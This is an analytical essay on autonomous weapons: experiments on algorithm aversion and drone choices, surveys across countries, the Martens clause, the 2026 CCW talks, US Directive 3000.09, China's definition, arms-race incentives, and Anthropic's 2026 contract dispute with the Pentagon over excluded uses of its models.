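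### More aversion when more is at stake

In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023), 143 students at a German university played business owners choosing whether an algorithm or human experts would provide a service. The algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%. Participants drew from a pack of cards to determine whether the service succeeded, and earned €4 if it did, so choosing the experts cost them 40 cents on average. Each participant considered one of six services. Three could have grave consequences: driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal cases. The other three were matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather.

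The table sets their results beside the surgery choices in Bigman and Gray's last study.

| Decision | Human succeeds | Machine succeeds | Extra failures per 100 with the human | Share choosing the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky surgery, equal records | 75% | 75% | 0 | 93% |
| Risky surgery, better machine | 75% | 95% | 20 | 28% |
| Driving, scans and criminal cases | 60% | 70% | 10 | 49% |
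| Dating, recipes and weather | 60% | 70% | 10 | 29% |

Filiz and colleagues found that people reject the better option most often where failure does the most harm, a result they call "the tragedy of algorithm aversion". They had expected people to choose more carefully when the stakes were high.

The finding is suggestive, but the experiment was small, with 22 to 25 students per service, and the services differed in more than seriousness. People are used to computers forecasting the weather, for example. Participants also rated choosing recipes 7.9 out of 10 for seriousness, not far below the 8.7 they gave criminal cases, so it is unclear how they understood the question. No one was at risk of being misdiagnosed, and refusing the algorithm cost only 40 cents. That made refusal a cheap way to express a principle, and some of the same students might choose differently if the scan were their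 own.

### Drones that hit fewer civilians

*Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) reports the most informative experiment on weapons. In June 2022, the researchers asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-mandated operation against the armed group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village and can use either a drone whose remote pilot picks the target or one whose software picks it. Either drone may mistake civilians for insurgents. The researchers varied what they told participants about that risk, then asked which drone the commander should use.

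Of the participants who learned nothing about the size of the risk, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. The researchers report the other results as odds ratios, which imply roughly these shares:

| What participants learned about mistaking civilians for insurgents | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the size of the risk | 7% |
| Both drones carry the same risk | about 13% |
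| The piloted drone is modestly riskier | about 60% |
| The piloted drone is much riskier | about 65% |

A modest difference in risk therefore changed the preference of close to half of the participants. The first step, from 7% to 13%, is less certain because it did not hold up in some of the researchers' checks. The last step was too small to distinguish from chance. About a third of participants still wanted the pilot after reading that he was much more likely to kill civilians by mistake.

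Beliefs about errors explain part of the low starting point. The researchers showed the version without risk figures to another 300 Americans, who on average put the chance of misidentification at 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Choosing the pilot makes sense for anyone who believes that, and the belief is hard to refute without published error rates for real weapons. But participants who thought the risks were about equal also leaned towards the pilot, so the preference doesn't come only from fear of mistakes.

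Legal responsibility for deaths had no detectable effect on which drone people chose. One group read that both drones carried the same risk and that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for any unlawful killing. They were no more willing to choose the autonomous drone than people who had read only that the risk was equal. In a further survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than other respondents to choose it.

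The evidence on dignity is only slightly stronger. A month after the main experiment, 836 of the participants answered questions about whether even terrorists deserve dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether a machine that carries out executions would violate prisoners' dignity. Those who scored higher on these questions were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. Some link was almost inevitable because the second question is so similar to the choice between drones, but the link faded when the piloted drone was riskier. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by the piloted drone and being killed by the autonomous one, although 41% thought it less ethical for the autonomous drone to kill.

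People give different reasons when pollsters ask for them directly. In a 2020 Ipsos poll cited by Rosendorf and colleagues, 66% of those who opposed autonomous weapons said the weapons would "cross a moral line", while 42% worried about malfunctions. Someone can sincerely believe that autonomous weapons cross a moral line and still choose one when it would spare civilians, because sparing civilians is also a moral reason.

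### Beyond the United States

The same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann ran a similar study in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China (Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, *Mind over Metal*, 2026). They wanted to know whether Americans are unusual, and whether earlier experiments had inflated support for autonomous weapons by describing the enemy as terrorists. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about targeting risks had similar effects in all four countries. Changing the enemy from a terrorist group to an aggressive state made no significant difference. Support was higher in China than in the other three countries.

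*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked more broadly how appropriate people find military uses of AI. In January 2026, 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries rated six uses on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system had the least support in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89.

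Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to people's views of the six uses taken together, though it did predict lower support for the fully autonomous system. Whether people thought AI was generally good for society was a much better predictor, even for that system. People who worried more about AI's risks were slightly more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they expected rival countries to have military AI.

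Jungherr and colleagues did not tell respondents how often any system made mistakes or what a human alternative would do, so their survey can't show how much risk people would accept. They also described the autonomous weapon as defensive, and they think moral opposition would probably have mattered more if they had asked about an offensive one.

### A machine that reasons like a person

Some of the aversion may be to unfamiliar reasoning rather than to machines as such. *Position* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) asked 150 Americans to choose between three equally accurate kinds of AI. One could not explain its decisions. The other two explained theirs accurately, but one reasoned in a way that might feel foreign, while the other was designed to reason as a thoughtful, informed person would.

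Clear majorities preferred the third kind in 5 of 16 areas, including military targeting, medical allocation and bail. People tended to prefer the foreign reasoning for finding software faults and flagging credit-card fraud. The descriptions were a little loaded, since few people would turn down a "thoughtful, informed" adviser in favour of a strange one. Accuracy was also equal, so people gave up none by following their preference, which may not hold if error rates differ even slightly.

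People could have a practical reason for this preference. An officer who recognises how a system reasons is more likely to predict where it will fail, which an average accuracy figure doesn't show. If people want this predictability, engineers might be able to provide it without putting a person in charge of each decision. That would not satisfy someone who thinks only a being with feelings may decide to kill, however human the system's reasoning looked.

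### The case that it is a bias

In *Robophobia*, the legal scholar Andrew Keane Woods argues that people hold machines to unreasonable standards and that this harms others. He invents a man called Alfred who prefers human doctors, drives himself because he overrates his own driving, and trusts his intuition over his bank's loan software. Alfred may choose a worse surgeon for himself, but he also chooses one for his child, endangers people on the road and loses his bank's money.

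Woods wants governments to compare each machine with the person it would replace, and he thinks we should accept much more risk from algorithms than we now do. In many areas he would reverse the default, so that the machine does the job unless someone makes a good case for a human. He would even accept a machine that is worse than people if there is strong reason to expect that it will soon do better.

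That last proposal is much easier to defend for cars than for weapons. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If cars that were 20% more dangerous than human drivers did all the driving for a year, about 8,000 more people would die. If the cars then improved enough to halve the original toll, the lives saved would outnumber those extra deaths in less than five months. Engineers could learn much of the same from a small fleet, though, with far fewer deaths. With weapons, the people who died while the software improved would often be foreign civilians who would not benefit from the next version, and an army that cannot tell which strikes were mistakes may not improve the software at all.

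Woods counts the campaign against autonomous weapons as robophobia, a bias against machines, and cites Arkin's case for robot soldiers. But Arkin's case was about what robots might achieve, and it is not a bias to doubt a machine that has no public record. The charge of robophobia fits better where machines have a good record, as defibrillators do.

Woods also sets aside any right to have a human perform certain tasks. That assumes an answer to the main question, because people who value a human decision for its own sake would say he has left out part of what matters. Elsewhere, he accepts that accuracy is not the only goal and that patients may benefit from human doctors who treat them with respect.

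### The case that it is a moral judgement

The opposing view is that the public is making a moral judgement, which governments should respect as they respect other widely held values. The experiments partly support this. When the doctor and the computer were equally good, 93% of participants chose the doctor, which can't be a harmful mistake because it added no risk. Some of Rosendorf and colleagues' participants also wrote that killing should be done by human hands, or that computers lack compassion.

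For most people, however, the judgement seems to work as a tiebreaker. They follow it when the options are equally good and set it aside when the machine is clearly better. If they were firmly convinced that machines must never decide to kill, a modest difference in risk should not have changed so many choices. The minority who stayed with the human might have that conviction, or they might not have believed the figures, which would be understandable when a researcher asserts that an imaginary weapon is safe. The experiments cannot distinguish between these two groups.

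Even a sincere moral judgement that a human should stay in charge does not settle who should bear the extra risk. Woods distinguishes between choosing for oneself and choosing for others. A patient who insists on a human surgeon accepts that risk personally, whereas an American who prefers the piloted drone accepts it on behalf of a Nigerian village.

### The Martens clause

Public moral judgement may count directly in the law of war. The Martens clause first appeared in the Hague Convention of 1899, and states repeated it in the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions. Under the clause, people in situations no treaty covers are still protected by principles of international law derived from established custom, the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch relied on it in 2012 to argue against fully autonomous weapons. Lawyers disagree about whether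 the clause makes a weapon unlawful because it offends the public conscience, or only reminds states that the general principles of law still apply where no treaty does.

In 2013, the political scientist Charli Carpenter tested the claim that autonomous weapons violate the public conscience and found that about 55% of Americans opposed them. In a later study, Michael Horowitz told some participants that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Support rose, and he concluded that it was too early to make that claim.

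Carpenter objected that conscience concerns what people think is right, not what they find useful. In her view, Horowitz had asked people to "turn their consciences off" by having them consider the military advantages but none of the drawbacks. She preferred to ask a neutral question and let people explain their answers in their own words.

Horowitz replied in 2016 that he had claimed only to show that opinion depends on context, not to measure the public conscience. Most people know little about these weapons, so their first answer may not reflect a settled view. A neutral question also has problems, because someone who dislikes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones for reasons unrelated to autonomy. He had not tested a scenario in which the weapons were worse than the alternatives, but suspected it would increase opposition.

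Carpenter was right that a preference for protecting one's own troops is weak evidence about the public conscience. But her objection doesn't apply to the later drone experiment, in which the autonomous weapon's advantage was that it would mistake fewer civilians for insurgents. A public conscience should include concern for civilians, and that concern made many people more favourable to the autonomous weapon. Polls are therefore poor evidence that autonomous weapons violate the public conscience however well they perform. They are better evidence that it is against the public conscience to use weapons that make more fatal mistakes than people do, as many people currently expect autonomous weapons to.

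Everyone surveyed about the Nigerian scenario was American, and the nine-country survey did not include Ukraine or any other country where the fighting is taking place. People who live under armed drones might care more than these respondents about the number of mistakes, or about who chooses the targets.

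## What do law and military policy require today?

A commander who launches an autonomous weapon has to obey international humanitarian law and their government's orders, and may also have to follow the software supplier's terms. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and UNESCO's text and the nuclear powers' pledges are voluntary.

| Rules | Whom they bind | Force |
|---|---|---|
| International humanitarian law | States, armed groups and individual fighters | Legally binding, and serious breaches are war crimes |
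| The CCW's guiding principles (2019) | Nobody | Political, though the member states adopted them by consensus |
| US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 | The department and the US armed forces | An internal order, which the department can amend |
| A supplier's terms of use | The customer who signed them | A contract, which the two sides can renegotiate |

### How existing law applies

Humanitarian law applies to an autonomous weapon both when an army acquires it and when somebody uses it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own rules.

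A weapon fails the check if nobody can aim it at a specific military objective or limit its effects. The ICRC says this rules out weapons that their users cannot understand or predict. It thinks these probably include complex swarms that rely on machine learning, because a commander could at best know how likely each of a swarm's possible actions is.

A weapon that passes the check can still be used unlawfully. A tank or military radar is a military objective by nature and remains one, but a house is one only while fighters use it, and they may leave between the weapon's launch and its strike. The ICRC thinks a weapon that relies on a general target profile is difficult, if not impossible, to use lawfully against objects whose status can change in this way, and it says much the same about using one against people.

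The law does not settle how many attacks an autonomous weapon makes, a question that mattered for Roff and Moyes's account of control. The ICRC holds that each time a weapon selects and engages a target, it makes a separate attack, and that all of these attacks begin when a person activates the weapon. On this view, an officer who sends robots into a town may start dozens of attacks at once. The ICRC accepts that others read the law differently.

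### Is the existing law enough?

Russia has long held that existing law is sufficient. In 2019 it argued that states could deal with any concerns through "faithful implementation of the existing international legal norms" (Sauer 2021, *Stepping back from the brink*). The United States also relies on existing law and wants to keep exploring lawful uses of autonomy, partly because better machines might help armies follow the law more closely, as Arkin also argues.

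Israel told the CCW's experts in September 2026 that the law requires a reasonable effort before an attack to assess the expected harm using the information available. It said that an attack is not unlawful just because nobody could foresee everything the weapon would do, and that surprises are common in war.

Most governments at the CCW disagree, arguing that the drafters of the existing rules did not have automated targeting in mind. The ICRC likewise argues that the rules presuppose a person judging a particular context, while an autonomous weapon separates that judgement from the strike by hours or kilometres. The ICRC expects armies to increase that separation if there are no agreed limits on it.

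Israel is right that the law has never demanded perfect foresight, but "reasonable" is a hard standard to apply when nobody has said how large an area or how many hours a commander can reasonably judge in advance. Existing law is clear enough to rule out robots that mistake crutches for rifles, but much less clear about robots that would kill 50 civilians where soldiers would kill 100. If those robots could recognise surrender and injury, existing law would probably allow them, so anyone who thinks a machine should never select a person to kill needs new law.

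### The ICRC's proposed treaty

The ICRC wants a treaty with two prohibitions. One covers autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The other covers weapons that soldiers use, or engineers design, to target people directly. The treaty would restrict all other autonomous weapons in four ways:

- It would limit the types of target.
- It would limit how long, how widely and on what scale the weapon operates.
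- It would confine use to situations without civilians or civilian objects.
- It would require effective human supervision and the ability to intervene in time and switch the weapon off, or, where necessary, a way for the weapon to destroy or disable itself.

The ship's gun at sea could meet these conditions, but the town robots would be illegal no matter how accurate they became. The loitering munition that hunts crewed air-defence vehicles from dawn to dusk is harder to judge. Its targets are military by nature, but it is hard to be sure that an area ten kilometres square will contain no civilians, and the commander's plan includes no supervision.

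The ban on targeting people also has an odd result when applied to this munition. It would stop a machine from selecting a soldier on foot but not an air-defence vehicle with the same soldier inside. If the objection to machine killing is about dignity, this distinction is hard to defend, because the vehicle's crew also die on a machine's selection. It makes more sense as a rule about error, because a machine could mistake a farmer for a soldier or fail to recognise raised hands as surrender, and these mistakes don't arise when the target is an air-defence vehicle.

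Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) proposes similar prohibitions but places them under a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over "the use of force". Human Rights Watch chose that phrase over "weapons systems" so that the duty would still apply as technology changed and would cover the police as well as armies.

### From the 2019 principles to the September text

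In 2019 the CCW's members adopted eleven guiding principles. The second requires people to retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, across the weapon's whole life cycle, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". It covers who is responsible for a strike but does not specify who selects the target, so a commander who sends out the munition at dawn and accepts the blame for whatever it hits has arguably complied.

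Four years later, the members told a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch chair drafted them in a "rolling text", revised after each round of talks. By September 2026, more than 70 states supported using the experts' work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

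The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ..." that can kill by "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", all "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari analyses this definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

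Sari notes that an earlier draft required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The chair thought the new wording meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it because a modern network may link a sensor, an analysis program and a launcher for one strike and different ones for the next. Since the definition depends on what the combination is *capable* of, a sensor that might someday send data to an autonomous weapon could count as part of one, and states might then have to review its legality.

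Drones such as the Altius can reportedly run a whole mission, though their operators still approve each target. The word "capable" in the definition seems to include them too, because an army could remove the approval step without changing the hardware. Including them is sensible, provided the rules attached to the definition depend on how people use the weapon.

Those rules lost much of their content in the last week. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, compares the final report with the draft of 5 June. The June draft required "human judgement and control" in the use of these weapons. Some delegations wanted "control and human judgement" instead, where "human" describes only the judgement, so a machine could supply the control. Pakistan, which wanted the original order, had explained in 2025 that judgement means deciding, for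 example, whether a target is lawful and whether the civilian harm would be excessive, while control means being able to act on that decision by starting, changing or stopping an attack. The magazine reports that the United States and others got "human control" removed.

Other provisions disappeared entirely:

- People had to be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain what the weapon does.
- Nobody could use a weapon whose effects they could not anticipate and limit as the law requires.
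- The weapon could not substantially change its own targets or mission without a person's approval.
- States had to limit the number of engagements a weapon could make by itself.

Russia, India and Israel found terms such as "traceable" unclear. Turkey argued that nobody can expect a system that learns to be absolutely predictable. Pakistan replied that nobody had asked for absolute predictability. The United States objected to the second provision because another paragraph already limited these weapons to lawful use. Austria could not understand the objection, since the provision restated existing duties and had been in the draft for a long time without complaint.

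The American point about duplication is a fair criticism of the drafting, but it weakens the claim that existing law is enough. If the law already forbids using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate, writing this down would add no new restriction for a law-abiding army. Israel's objection suggests that states do not agree that the law forbids it, and a treaty could settle that. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the weakened text did not reflect all the progress the experts had made but was still a sufficient basis for negotiations.

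### The November conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November 2026, had to decide whether to start negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. Jurist reported that the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. But the CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

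Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. According to NPR and Politico reports relayed in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, and Russia's veto forced the delegates to continue informally. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts.

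*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the clearest account of the negotiations over wording, though its author's organisation, Lex International, favours a treaty. By Thursday evening, the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday, a "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term nobody could quite explain, and later "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday, the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases, and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised him to agree to negotiations of any kind. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

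The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument by consensus, and states will decide only afterwards whether it is binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a significant achievement but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a binding treaty.

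Russia's stated reasons for refusing to negotiate were that existing law already governs these weapons and that any outcome must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Neither reason explains refusing to negotiate at all, because under the consensus rule Russia could have rejected any treaty it disliked. It may have wanted to avoid the pressure that builds once negotiations have a name and a deadline. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters of a treaty feared leaving with nothing, which would explain why they accepted so little.

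### The American directive

The US Department of Defense has the most detailed public rules, Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". American officials have explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, since the right level depends on the weapon and the setting. The judgment covers how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not include approving each target.

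The directive gives the phrase some content by setting requirements for engineering and training. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must keep its attacks within the period and area the commander intended, and must stop or ask for further instructions if it cannot. Operators need training and understandable controls. These duties closely resemble Horowitz and Scharre's three components, which is unsurprising because both men had worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon.

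Three senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The directive exempts several kinds of system, including supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles with people aboard by firing at objects such as missiles. A ship's gun used this way is exempt, but the loitering munition and the town robots would need the senior review. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary can waive that review, but not the separate legal review.

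The directive forbids no category of autonomous weapon. It could permit a robot that selects people as targets if the three officials approved it and the lawyers thought it could comply with the law. The directive therefore sets a demanding procedure without determining the result, much like the procedural reading of the Asilomar principle. Its weakness is that the officials who apply it work for the department that wants the weapons, and outsiders rarely learn what they approved. Congress has reduced this problem slightly by requiring the Pentagon to report changes to the directive.

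Two developments in 2026 put more pressure on this system. In January the department adopted an AI strategy that calls for faster adoption and for contracts allowing "any lawful use" of the AI it buys. In October it set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Neither changes what "appropriate" means, but a command created to fight with autonomous systems will have reasons to want reviews to be quick or not required.

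### China's narrow category

China has supported the idea of a prohibition more openly than the United States, but its definition covers almost no weapons. Its 2022 paper to the CCW described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by five features. They are lethal, operate without human control at any point in the task, cannot be stopped once they start, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations.

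If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, adding a stop button would be enough to exempt it. The town robots would then be acceptable in principle because an operator can stop them, although ordinary law would still forbid their indiscriminate attacks. Armies have little use for a weapon they can never switch off, so the ban would barely restrict China. China describes "acceptable" weapons as always under human control, but it means that people can suspend them at any time.

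The American directive therefore sets stricter requirements for the weapons an army is likely to build, while China's paper is firmer about weapons that nobody wants. The comparison is also uneven because China's paper is a diplomatic position, and China has published no comparable rules for how its own forces approve autonomous weapons.

### What restraint might cost

Governments that resist a treaty say it would weaken them against rivals. Sauer favours regulation but acknowledges that autonomous weapons have military advantages. The best known are speed, which he thinks is the greater advantage, and resistance to jamming. A weapon that does not transmit is also harder to detect, and one operator can manage dozens or hundreds of machines, which matters to a country short of soldiers.

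How much of the military benefit of autonomy a treaty would remove depends on its wording. In Ukraine, much of the benefit against jamming has come from drones that steer themselves to a target the pilot has already picked, which the ICRC does not count as autonomous weapons. Speed matters most in missile defence, which the ICRC's proposal would still allow. The shortage of operators is a more serious obstacle to a treaty, because one person can fly few drones but could launch many that choose their own targets. An army would lose the most under the proposal when it wants to search for hidden targets deep in jammed territory, out of contact with any supervisor.

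The other fear is that restraint by one side rewards the other. An invented example shows how this can trap two rivals who would both prefer a world without the weapon. The numbers give one side's gain or loss:

| | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| It abstains | 0 | −4 |
| It builds | 3 | −1 |

Building is better whatever the rival does, since 3 beats 0 and −1 beats −4. Both therefore build and end up at −1, when both could have had 0. A treaty can fix this only if cheating is likely to come to light. If the rival discovers a secret programme with probability *q* and then builds the weapon too, the cheat expects

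3(1 − q) − q = 3 − 4q

Cheating is no longer worthwhile when *q* is above three-quarters. That threshold is hard to reach for autonomous weapons because, as Sauer points out, nobody can tell by looking at a weapon how much it depends on a person. Inspectors can count missiles, but an army could switch a drone between human-controlled and autonomous modes with a software update.

Rules on use may be easier to check than rules on possession. Investigators can examine captured drones, and records of a weapon's inputs and actions would show whether a person had approved a strike. At the September talks, the University of Nottingham's delegate defined traceability as recording this information, keeping it and being able to reconstruct it. States deleted the traceability requirement, which made it harder to give fearful states the reassurance they need.

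Sauer also thinks the advantage of moving first would be short. Software is easy to copy and can be stolen, and when he wrote, 38 countries and several armed groups already had armed drones. Once both sides have fast autonomous weapons, each has a reason to strike early, and their machines may escalate a clash before anyone can intervene. He concludes that the long-term risks outweigh the military gains. He may be right about the world as a whole, but a government that expects to be invaded next year will care more about defending itself than about long-term risks.

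### What earlier bans suggest

Past treaties support both sides of this argument. The preemptive 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons left states free to use lasers for surgery and against equipment. Human Rights Watch takes this as proof that states can prohibit a new weapon without giving up the underlying technology. Sauer finds the precedent less encouraging because blinding lasers were an exotic weapon that armies could easily do without.

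Anti-personnel mines are a better comparison, since they were cheap, common and useful. The 1997 treaty banned mines that a victim sets off but let armies keep using mines that a soldier detonates after looking at the target. It required human control while preserving part of the weapon's military value, much as a rule requiring a person to choose each human target would. The treaty's supporters negotiated it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) because they had grown tired of that forum, which had agreed only to restrict mines. Løvold expects supporters of rules on autonomous weapons to look for another forum too.

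The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they were leaving it because of the threat from Russia. All five had decent alternatives to mines and a strong commitment to international law, so their departure is good evidence that a ban is fragile where a dangerous neighbour has not accepted it. Most members have stayed and destroyed their stocks, so the departures don't show that the ban failed.

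Armies would probably find autonomy harder to give up than either weapon, because it can improve almost any weapon they own. The states whose support matters most are therefore unlikely to accept a ban on all autonomous weapons. A ban on those that search for and attack people in populated areas looks more realistic, because armies would give up less and it would prevent the uses that most worry everyone else.

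### The Department of War and Anthropic

In February 2026 the dispute over limits moved from diplomacy to a Pentagon contract. The American AI company Anthropic had agreed in July 2025 to supply the Pentagon under a deal worth up to $200 million, but it excluded two uses of its Claude models: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved. The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, demanded that the company accept any lawful use.

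The department argued that it had no plans for either excluded use and that deciding what is lawful was its own responsibility. It did not want a supplier to be able to restrict military operations, perhaps while they were under way. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 26 February that the company did not object to autonomous weapons as such and that they might prove critical to national defence. But he said current AI models were not reliable enough to power them, and that the company would not knowingly supply a product that put soldiers and civilians at risk.

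The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. That night OpenAI announced an agreement with the department that it said included human responsibility for the use of force, including by autonomous weapons. This provision is close to the CCW's 2019 principle and has the same gap, because a commander can be responsible for a strike without having chosen its target. The war with Iran began the day after, while Claude was still in use in the Maven targeting system.

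Anthropic sued, claiming that the government was punishing it for its views. In March a federal judge in California suspended the president's order and the designation. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Both rulings were interim and concerned how the government may treat a supplier. Neither court decided whether a company may set limits on weapons, or whether the limits were wise.

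### Who should decide what to delegate?

The department has a better claim to authority than the company because voters can remove a government but not a company's board. It would also be strange for a country's defence to depend on its suppliers' consciences. A company may still refuse to sell, just as weapons makers and doctors may refuse some work, but refusing achieves little if a competitor quickly takes the contract.

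Anthropic is better placed than the government to judge one question, whether its own model is fit for the purpose. If it believes the model is unfit, it should say so, whatever the buyer wants. The directive already requires evidence that a weapon works in realistic conditions, so the government could answer such a warning by publishing more about its tests. Promising to stay within the law would not answer it, because an unreliable weapon may be lawful until somebody shows how unreliable it is.

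"Any lawful use" also protects people only as far as the law does, and the law has no explicit rule about machines that select people to kill. The directive fills part of this gap, but the same department writes it, applies it and can waive the review it requires. Congress could put the main limits into a statute, which a later secretary could not change alone. The statute could, for example, require a person to choose each human target except in an emergency, while leaving the choice of ships' guns to the navy.

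With a statute, Americans would still be deciding how to regulate weapons they would mostly use abroad. People living where the weapons are used have no vote in Congress and no contract with the supplier, and only an international treaty would give their governments a say. The CCW operates by consensus, so those governments have little influence there when a military power objects. A treaty negotiated elsewhere by majority could be stricter and arrive sooner, but Russia and the United States would probably not sign it, so their autonomous weapons would remain subject only to the general law and their own rules.
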